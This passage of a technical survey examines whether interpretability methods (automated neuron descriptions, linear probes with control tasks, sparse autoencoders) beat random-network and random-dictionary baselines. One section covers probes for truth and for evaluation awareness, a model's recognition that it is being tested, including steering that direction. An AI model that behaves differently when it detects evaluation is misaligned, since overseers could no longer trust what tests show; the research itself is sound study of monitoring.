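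Instead of abstaining, this pipeline relies on scores. Paulo and colleagues expect a latent without a simple meaning to get a description with a poor score, which users can filter out. This works only if meaningless latents score poorly, and Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points can score close to fully trained ones. A good score also doesn't prove that a description is correct. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), even GPT-4's most confident explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates, and the neurons had little of the causal effect that the explanations implied. The passages used for scoring also usually come from the same collection as those used to write the description, so a description of neuron 221 as "questions about songs" might predict its activations on other Quora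 questions reasonably well and still fail on novels.

### An image explainer that passed

In *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, Yang, Kim and Joo (2022) ran a null control on LaViSE, their method for describing the filters in an image network. Filters are the network's pattern detectors. LaViSE uses a trained model to map the network's response to an image to a point in a space of word meanings. For each filter, it takes the images that activate the filter most, collects the words nearest to their points and lists those that appear most often.

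To score the words, Yang and colleagues used photos in which people had marked and named the objects. If a marked object overlapped enough with the region that activated a filter, its name counted as a correct concept for that filter. LaViSE's top 20 words included 37.3 percent of the correct concepts in a network trained on ImageNet, compared with 3.4 percent in a network with random weights. Even the first layer of the trained network, which is hard to describe in words, reached 9.2 percent.

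Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that LaViSE explains only what a network has learned. The control shows that the score distinguishes a trained network from a random one, whereas the BERT annotators' judgments couldn't distinguish neurons from random directions. But LaViSE can't return an empty list, so a user would still get words for a random filter and, without marked photos to check them against, couldn't tell that they were wrong.

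### Letting the explainer answer "no pattern"

Several prompts published in 2025 and 2026 leave little room for abstention. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reprints a common one in which every explanation starts with "the main thing this neuron does is find", so the model only has to finish the sentence. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), the explainer must fill in a field with "the most clear patterns observed". If the examples are uninformative, the prompt in *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tells the model to summarize whatever pattern it can infer and still end with a one-sentence description. *DLM-Scope* (2026) has a prompt that allows the answer "None", but that prompt is for the scorer, which gives this answer when no test passage fits the description.

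Other prompts allow for directions without a clear meaning. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, studied a small add-on that improves a model's reasoning and reads a single direction at each place where it attaches. They asked GPT-5-mini to describe each direction in at most ten words, to note if there was no clear single explanation, and to classify the direction as clear, broad but consistent, or a mixture that the description didn't fit. GPT-5-mini rated only 22 percent of the add-on's directions as clear. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the add-on's activations, and GPT-5-mini rated 62 percent of its latents as clear and another 22 percent as broad but consistent, which leaves about 16 percent in the last class.

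GPT-5-mini therefore used the option, but it is hard to say whether it did so in the right cases. Ward and colleagues compared the add-on with ordinary neurons, not with random directions. The model also judged each direction from the same top examples it had just described. If a random direction's top examples share a pattern, as they did in BERT, the model could put that direction in the best class.

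*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) lets GPT-4o and human experts label a latent "Uncategorized" when the evidence doesn't support any single interpretation. The two experts, who could see GPT-4o's suggestions, agreed on 84.2 percent of latents. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allow GPT-5.5 to answer "Uninterpretable" instead of speculating. They use its descriptions to work out how tasks are divided among the parts of a language model. They included the option as a precaution and did not set out to test it.

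In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let human reviewers decide whether to abstain. Their software shows a reviewer the examples that activate a latent, along with scored explanations from three language models. The reviewer can label the latent "Noisy Activation" if the examples have no coherent pattern. But when the examples were ambiguous, the machine-written explanations anchored the reviewers' judgments. People may be less likely to conclude that there is no pattern after reading a fluent description of one, which is a reason to have reviewers look at the examples first.

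Permission to abstain can't remove the BERT illusion by itself, because an explainer given ten questions about songs would be wrong to answer that they have no pattern. The explainer also needs different evidence. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the top examples were often specific but didn't fit the rest of a latent's activations. Sampling evenly from strong and weak activations could instead produce descriptions too broad to be useful. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. Abstaining would have been justified if the explainer had been given neuron 221's top sentences from Quora, Wikipedia and the novels together.

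## Probes that succeed on random labels and random representations

An explainer who describes a direction has to come up with the property. A researcher who trains a probe picks the property in advance, so anyone can check the probe's accuracy on new examples. But that accuracy can be high even if the network has learned nothing about the property, because it can come from the probe's own learning or from the words in the input.

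Take part-of-speech tagging, where each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "past-tense verb". From a trained network's activation h at each word, a linear probe computes

softmax(Ah + b)

Each tag has its own row in the matrix A. The tag's score is the dot product of that row with h, plus a constant from b. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two tags, scores of 2 and 0 would become 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts A and b, but not the network, until the correct tags get high probabilities.

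Even if the probe then tags 97 percent of the words in new sentences correctly, that doesn't by itself show that the network represents grammar. Although the network was not trained on tags and a linear probe is simple, the probe may have learned the tagging during its own training.

### Giving every word a random tag

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. In what they call a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition and "the" as a past-tense verb. No network has learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word from its activation and memorizing its tag.

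Each word keeps the same random tag wherever it appears, so a probe that has memorized the tags scores well on new sentences that reuse those words. If every occurrence got a fresh random tag, no probe could beat guessing on new sentences, and the test could not measure memorization.

They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Their activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018 built out of LSTMs, which are networks that read one word at a time and carry a running summary along. On ELMo's first layer they compared a linear probe with one that had a hidden layer of 1,000 units:

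- linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- probe with a hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The larger probe is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe but much less selective. It memorizes random tags so well that its 97.3 percent accuracy is only weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe also memorizes, getting 71 percent of the random tags right.

Rankings of layers can reverse in the same way. Earlier researchers concluded that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech better than its second, because probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate, but probes on the second layer are more selective.

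| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained LSTM | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that probes use word identity as a shortcut to the tag.

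Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cost almost no accuracy on the real tags, so most of the probe's capacity had been useless for the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the usual way to restrain it, didn't reliably help. (Feeding the probe sparse autoencoder latents is another way to constrain it, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found no consistent gain over ordinary probes.)

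The most selective probe isn't always the best one to use, though. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each word always pointed to itself or to the sentence's first or last word. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0 on the real task, possibly because some of the grammar is encoded in a form it can't decode.

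Control tasks are still in use, adapted to the shortcuts a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching a hidden state into a model will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the layers of interest beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

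### Why random layers keep the words

The last row of the table comes from an untrained LSTM running on ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe on it tags 96.3 percent of words correctly and has a selectivity of 20.6. A probe can therefore have high selectivity even when the network's layers haven't learned the property being probed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property, which may still be true.

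Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) had already noticed how well untrained networks do. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, they probed vectors that represented whole sentences. One of their encoders was an LSTM with random weights, fed with pretrained word vectors. A probe on its output could tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent after the same LSTM had been trained to translate English into French. For the tense of the main verb, the untrained and trained versions scored 89.2 and 89.5 percent, and averaging the word vectors gave 89.1. Word vectors carry tense, and in 95.2 percent of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common one in the sentence, so a probe could usually get the tense right without finding the main verb.

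A small example shows why random weights don't destroy this information. In this example, the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "run" is (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, −1) gives the noun a score of 1 and the verb a score of −1. A random layer then multiplies each vector by the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), so "cat" becomes (2, 1) and "run" becomes (−1, 1). The old weights now give 1 and −2, but a new probe with weights (2/3, −1/3) restores the scores of 1 and −1. A square random matrix is almost always invertible, so the probe can learn to undo it during training. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which lose some information. But random weights don't tend to discard word identity specifically, whereas a network trained to translate may drop details that don't help it translate.

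For the same reason, a random projection is a poor null control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses a model's activations to 64 numbers with a random matrix, and notes that the result can't serve as a chance baseline because much of the original information may survive. It uses shuffled labels to estimate chance, and a classifier that sees only the text to measure how well the words alone predict the labels.

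In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tested whether an untrained network's activations preserve information about the input words. They trained classifiers to name a neighboring word from an LSTM's activation, and the classifiers were more accurate on untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. A probe that can recognize a word and its neighbors can memorize combinations, such as that "run" is a noun after "a" and a verb after "to". Memorizing them takes many examples, so Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data to 1 percent. With all the data, first-layer tagging accuracy had been similar for an untrained LSTM (93.8 percent) and the language model trained on the most text (96.7 percent). With 1 percent of the data, accuracy fell only to 94.8 percent for the trained model but to 74.5 percent for the untrained one, which is worse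 than giving each word its most frequent tag.

### Film reviews in a randomized BERT

In its film review experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* first runs a deliberately careless analysis on the 300 sentences. It correlates sentiment with each of the main directions of variance at every layer of the randomized BERT and marks every correlation significant at the 5 percent level. Some correlations pass, as one in twenty would by chance, and a standard correction for multiple tests removes them. The experiment then uses a probe, whose above-chance accuracy is harder to remove because traces of words like "awful" survive the random layers.

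A larger version of the experiment, in the paper's appendix, compares the trained BERT with 100 copies that have different random weights, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained network did much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers trended toward a difference. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because each probe had to fit 768 weights to about 900 sentences, and a test that small can easily miss a real difference.

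For parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed above the random copies, and the effect sizes shrank substantially. The third task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, using the language model Pythia-160M. Here the randomized copies kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that go into the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random layers reduced this to 38 percent by the last layer, while trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. So the trained layers add some geographic information, but much of what a probe finds is already in the embeddings.

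Whether a tool abstains would depend on which of the two baselines its probes had to beat. A tool that only required probes to beat guessing would report sentiment in a network that has learned nothing. Requiring them to beat random networks would make the tool abstain on parts of speech in many layers of BERT, even though the tags are easy to read there. The paper warns against concluding from such an abstention that the information is missing.

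Probes with equal accuracy can also rely on different information. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) cautions that a probe on a randomized model may pick up only low-level patterns such as word identity, which makes it a misleading baseline. For ELMo's second layer, the difference appears only when the two controls are combined. Its probe beats the untrained LSTM's by only 0.3 points on real tags but by more than 10 on selectivity, so it presumably depends less on recognizing individual words.

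### Should a good probe fail at something?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. Activations can't contain more information about the tags than the sentence they were computed from, and if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much. A probe only gives a lower estimate of that amount, so a more accurate probe gives a closer one. On this view, a probe that predicts tags from a random network's activations is using information that is really there. I think the argument is correct, but it makes the presence of that information uninteresting, since the plain text contains it too.

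The same paper objects that control tasks are too unlike real ones. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorize the vocabulary and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. The paper instead proposes a control function, which keeps the labels and simplifies the representation. For example, it can replace each activation with a fixed vector for the word. "Love" then has the same vector in "they love soup" and "love hurts", so the drop in a probe's performance after the replacement measures how much the context contributed.

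*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its probes were substantially less accurate on random tags when they used a random model instead of a trained one. In the ELMo experiments, accuracy on random tags was higher on the untrained LSTM (75.7 percent), which still had trained word vectors as input, than on the trained layers (71.2 and 65.2 percent). Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so low selectivity can't be attributed to the probe alone.

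*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how much effort it takes to extract a property. It treats probing as sending a list of tags to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability of p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is ½ and about 5.5 bits when p is 1/45. In one version of the method, sender and receiver both train a probe on the tags sent so far, use it to encode the next batch, and repeat. The total number of bits is the description length. Real tags soon take few bits to send because the probe picks up general rules, while random tags take many bits for longer because the probe has to learn them word by word, even if it eventually gets nearly all of them right. The measure captures the difference that Zhang and Bowman saw when they cut the training data, without tuning the probe's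 size for selectivity.

### Truth and evaluation awareness

Safety researchers use probes to look for properties that might not show in a model's answers, such as whether it represents a statement as true. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four types of probe on true and false statements about animals, using the 12th layer of Llama-3.1-8B. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the model's trained weights, but only 0.50, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.50 with random weights.

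This gap is much larger than the one for sentiment in BERT, probably in part because the tasks differ. "Awful" by itself suggests a bad review, but no single word makes "a salmon is a fish" true and "a salmon is a mammal" false. A probe needs the combination of words, which random layers don't provide in an easily readable form. Bao and colleagues also read only the last token's activation, while the BERT experiment averaged over all tokens and so kept more information about individual words. Their result covers one topic and one layer, but it shows that these probes don't construct a truth direction from nothing.

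Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. In all six models studied, this direction separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, and random directions did not reproduce this. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter control, with random probes that match the statistics of the trained one, and adds simple classifiers based on prompt length and special tokens.

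A probe that beats a random direction has found something, but not necessarily the property it was trained to detect. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, and then rewrote ordinary chat messages as multiple-choice questions and word problems. The probe classified 94.5 percent of them as evaluations because it had learned to detect the benchmark format. When Devbunova retrained it on data that mixed both formats in both classes, the error fell to 7.2 percent. The true error may be higher, because all the non-evaluation prompts came from the same collection of chats, and the probe could have learned to recognize that collection. Comparing the probe with a random direction would not have exposed its reliance on format, since a random direction doesn't track format any better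 than it tracks evaluation.

### Encoded and used

A property is encoded in an activation if some probe can predict it from that activation. The network uses the property if its later computation depends on it. Probe accuracy is evidence only that the property is encoded, no matter how good the controls are.

Heidari and colleagues checked whether the prompts that the probe scored as most like evaluations were also the ones where the model remarked on being tested. They mostly weren't, with correlations below 0.19 in all six models. In four of the six, the correlation was lower than that of the best random direction. However, the models rarely made such remarks, so there was little data to correlate. Adding the direction to the activations made the remarks more common, by as much as 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in one model. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes,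 but this doesn't show that the model relies on it when nobody interferes.

Researchers often test whether a network uses a property by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the network's performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this deletion usually fails to remove the property. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as the activation (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y exactly from the second entry. If the network reads y from the second entry, its performance doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it never needed y. In Jiang's experiments, newly trained probes recovered the original accuracy in every case checked.

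Jiang therefore kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance, and compared the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy in relative terms, compared with less than 3 percent for the random deletions. One of the models had to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Deleting the single probe direction had lowered its accuracy by 0.02 percent, but deleting the whole set destroyed nearly all of it. Deletion did the most damage in different layers from those where probes worked best, so even a property the network uses may be easiest to read in a layer other than the one where it matters most.

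## Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks or given random directions

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels, so it can't be tested by shuffling labels, as a probe can. Researchers have instead randomized either the network that supplies the activations or the autoencoder's own dictionary. On several standard measures, both kinds of null control score close to an autoencoder trained normally on a trained network.

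### What the training rewards

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which sets how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. From an activation x it computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z lists how active each latent is, f is a function such as ReLU that turns many of the entries into zeros, each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimize the average of

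‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant λ, which penalizes using many latents.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and x is (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favors the single latent. The loss doesn't measure whether a direction means anything to a reader or whether the network uses it. Researchers hope that the directions that rebuild activations with a low penalty are the network's own features.

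Some newer designs drop the penalty. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an autoencoder that does no better than always returning the average activation.

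### Autoencoders on random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on four versions of Pythia models in five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first version was the trained model, and the second had the weights from before training. In the third, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. The fourth was the same as the third but kept the trained word embeddings.

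Another control used noise as the input. The network kept its trained weights, but each occurrence of a token such as "dog" got a new random vector. The activations then had no stable link to the words, so no description of the text should predict them.

The researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and did the fuzzing test, which involved judging from the description whether the right tokens were highlighted. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored relatively low, and the gap between randomized and trained versions narrowed as model size increased.

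Some of these descriptions are correct. In the copy that kept its embeddings, a latent in layer 16 responds to the word "record". Llama's description is about that word, and it scored 0.969. The random layers had only kept the word distinguishable from others, as random layers did for the probes on untrained networks.

Other scores are harder to explain. All five printed examples for a latent in layer 12 of the same copy contain the word fragment "unted", as in "undaunted" and "headhunted". Its description is about the token "ol", yet it scored 0.926. Either the latent also responds to "ol" in passages not printed, or the scorer found the right tokens without relying much on the description.

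In the noise control, Llama came close to abstaining on one latent, which it described as various tokens "with no specific part of speech or grammatical function standing out". That description scored 0.497. Most of its other descriptions in this control were vague lists of function words and nouns. There was little reason for similar descriptions of the randomized networks' latents, because many of them did have a pattern.

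### Counting how many tokens a latent responds to

Heap and colleagues expected the trained network's latents to be more abstract, and they used token entropy as a rough way to check. They took the passages that Llama had used to write a description, added up the latent's activation on each distinct token, and divided by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The entropy is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

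A latent that responds only to "record" has a single share of 1 and an entropy of 0. If half of its activation were on "record" and a quarter each on "album" and "song", the entropy would be 1.5 bits. (The published values for single latents are all below 1, so they are presumably rescaled.)

This measure did distinguish the trained model from the randomized ones. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, but it tended to be lower in the randomized models and didn't rise in the same way. This suggests that the randomized models' latents kept responding to one or a few tokens even in deeper layers.

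The noise control had consistently high entropy, though, so high entropy alone isn't evidence of meaning and has to be read together with the score. In the randomized networks, the more tokens a latent covered, the worse its description scored, but some latents in the trained network covered many tokens and still had good descriptions. One in layer 16 responds to numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers in addresses, which a network has to learn to treat alike. Its entropy is 0.414, compared with 0.001 for the "record" latent, and its score is 0.957.

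The measure would also miss some learned latents. A latent that responded to "bank" only when it meant the side of a river would have an entropy of zero, even though the network would have to use context to distinguish that meaning. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and don't present entropy as a direct measure of abstractness.

Llama's descriptions of latents can be misleading. A latent in a fully randomized network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". A reader who saw only this description would think the network had a concept of ownership.

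### Why random networks have sparse structure

Heap and colleagues propose two causes. One is that language is already in superposition when it enters the network, and random layers preserve this. If an input is a sparse combination of feature directions, x = Dz plus noise, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz plus different noise. The directions are now the columns of WD instead of D, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can look for the new directions as it would have looked for the old ones.

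This could work even without trained embeddings. A random embedding doesn't place related words near each other, but each token still has the same vector every time, and the input is about as sparse as it can be because each position contains exactly one token from the vocabulary.

The other possible cause is that random layers add sparse structure. To test this, Heap and colleagues made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise. At the same explained variance, autoencoders could represent the structured data much more sparsely than the noise. After both had passed through a small random network, the difference nearly disappeared, because the output was fairly sparse whatever the input. Word vectors also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through a random network.

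They leave open which cause matters more in Pythia. The noise control somewhat limits how much the second cause can explain, since sparse structure unconnected to the words can't produce a good description of them.

### One-layer models and chess

Earlier experiments had different results. Bricken and others found in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues see this as consistent with their own results, in which the gap was larger in smaller models. Karvonen and others found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. To explain this, Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare in the way that many words are, so the sparse structure of the data may not match the concepts.

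A simpler explanation may be that the disagreement comes more from the choice of measure than from the choice of network. The chess experiment checked latents against the state of the board, such as whether there is a knight on F3. A chess model reads a list of moves, and a piece's position depends on many of them, so no single token gives the answer. The probes for true and false statements also fell to about chance on random weights, probably for the same reason. In contrast, a latent that detects a single word can score highly on a measure based on descriptions of text.

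In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter relayed replies from Adam Karvonen, Samuel Marks and other interpretability researchers. They thought the results for random transformers were valid but partly explained by the pipeline that wrote and scored the descriptions. The commenter added that it was unsurprising for autoencoders to learn features of the data rather than the model.

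### Random dictionaries for a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They had three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent has a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when to use it.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
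- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs excite each latent. The autoencoder learns only a threshold for each latent and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on the commonly used measures. For the probing score, where guessing gives 0.5, they picked the latent that best separated positive from negative examples of a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trained a classifier on that latent alone.

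Causal editing tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. The researchers give the network the text "Paris is in France" and replace some of the latents on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the network continue as if Paris were in Japan but people there still spoke French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

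The headline comparisons are 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, with the fully trained autoencoder second in each pair. More detailed results for a BatchTopK autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active at a time, look less even:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
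| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform directions | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance of real activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

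The 0.87 and 0.73 come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder whose directions follow the covariance of real activations. No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on all three measures. The gaps are often small, but the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. These comparisons covered two models, three layers and two autoencoder designs, with three training runs each.

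The causal editing score also has a high floor. An edit that does nothing fails to change the target but preserves everything else, so it should score about 0.5. One baseline on Llama-3-8B had evidently failed to learn anything, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing score of exactly 0.500, and it still scored 0.485 for causal editing. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder in the table keeps only about a quarter of the trained autoencoder's advantage. In the other two layers, the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a near-tie there is not informative.

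The interpretability score is limited in a different way, because it depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and not on the latent's direction in the decoder. An autoencoder with random directions and a trained encoder can therefore have latents that are easy to describe. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control here, and it did much worse. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7, while the trained average was 0.90. Probing also depends only on when latents are active, but a trained encoder helps less there, since the soft-frozen versions have one and do little better than the frozen encoder.

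### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline and the least random. Korznikov and colleagues chose it because they had noticed that decoder directions stay near their starting points early in training. After 5 percent of the training steps, one autoencoder had reached an explained variance of 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions had hardly moved. They call this lazy training. If small adjustments to random directions are enough to achieve most of the final performance, an autoencoder restricted to small adjustments should perform nearly as well.

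A cosine of 0.8 leaves more room than it seems to. It corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees, and a direction at that limit has the form

0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (anything perpendicular to it)

In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature. The autoencoder can set the part with weight 0.6 to point almost entirely at the feature, which raises the cosine to about 0.62. This is 30 times the overlap expected by chance, though the resulting direction is still far from a copy of the feature.

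Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 latents is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This bound rules out exact alignment between a soft-frozen latent and the feature, but not partial alignment.

The table suggests that this leaning matters. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, each direction can turn by at most 18 degrees, yet the soft-frozen baseline explains 69 percent of the variance and scores 0.681 for causal editing. With a fully frozen decoder, the figures drop to 43 percent and 0.562. Since a small amount of learning recovers most of what a frozen decoder lacks, the soft-frozen baseline can't stand in for a random dictionary. It does show that a latent can score well even when its direction comes mostly from random initialization, which is a problem for anyone who wants to treat that direction as the network's own.

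### Three thousand features with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from a known dictionary of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation combined about 20 of these directions. The researchers gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, and counted a direction as recovered if some latent pointed nearly the same way.

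When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka, two other recent designs, also recovered almost none. Yet these three explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some features were thousands of times more common than others, as seems to happen in real networks, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent.

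TopK's success in the easier setting shows that the task was possible and that the other designs had learned a different dictionary. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that generated its data.

The 7 to 9 percent of features that were recovered were almost all among the most common ones. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8 percent of features account for roughly 55 percent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 percent for about 99 percent. A researcher who looked at active latents in random texts would therefore see the recovered features far out of proportion to their number. Someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for deception, would be much less likely to find it.

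TopK lost its advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the trained version. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success on the artificial data to the simplified setup.

### Weak metrics or meaningless latents?

If a trained dictionary and a random one get the same score, the tie doesn't show whether the trained one is no better or the score can't register the difference. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and explicitly not as a verdict against the method. Heap and colleagues also don't claim that autoencoders capture only what a random network contains.

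Two papers provide separate evidence that the metrics are weak. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard suite that also supplied the probing and editing tests above. Two other measures in the suite failed so badly that Chanin recommends dropping them, and the rest were noisier and less able to distinguish autoencoders than researchers had assumed. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores depend heavily on choices in the scoring pipeline, so they can't be treated as stable properties of the latents.

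Testing the latents themselves requires a network whose features are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) built a small language model for children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer can be active at a time. Each active neuron adds one fixed vector to the layer's output, and an autoencoder trained on that output should find these vectors. On average, the latent closest to a neuron's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.465 with it. A random dictionary of the same size would reach about 0.24, so the autoencoder had learned something about these vectors but was far from recovering them. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the output, reached 0.709.

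The neurons of this model had an average auto-interpretability score of 0.866, almost the same as the soft-frozen latents in Gemma. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ. But if units that a network actually computes with score no higher than directions kept close to random ones, a high score isn't enough to show that a latent is such a unit.

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026), the closest thing to a published reply from another researcher, also criticizes the measurements. It examines experiments that switch off one latent and record how much the network's next-token predictions change. Researchers usually do this at the token where the latent is most active. That token depends on the dictionary, so two dictionaries are often compared at different places in the text.

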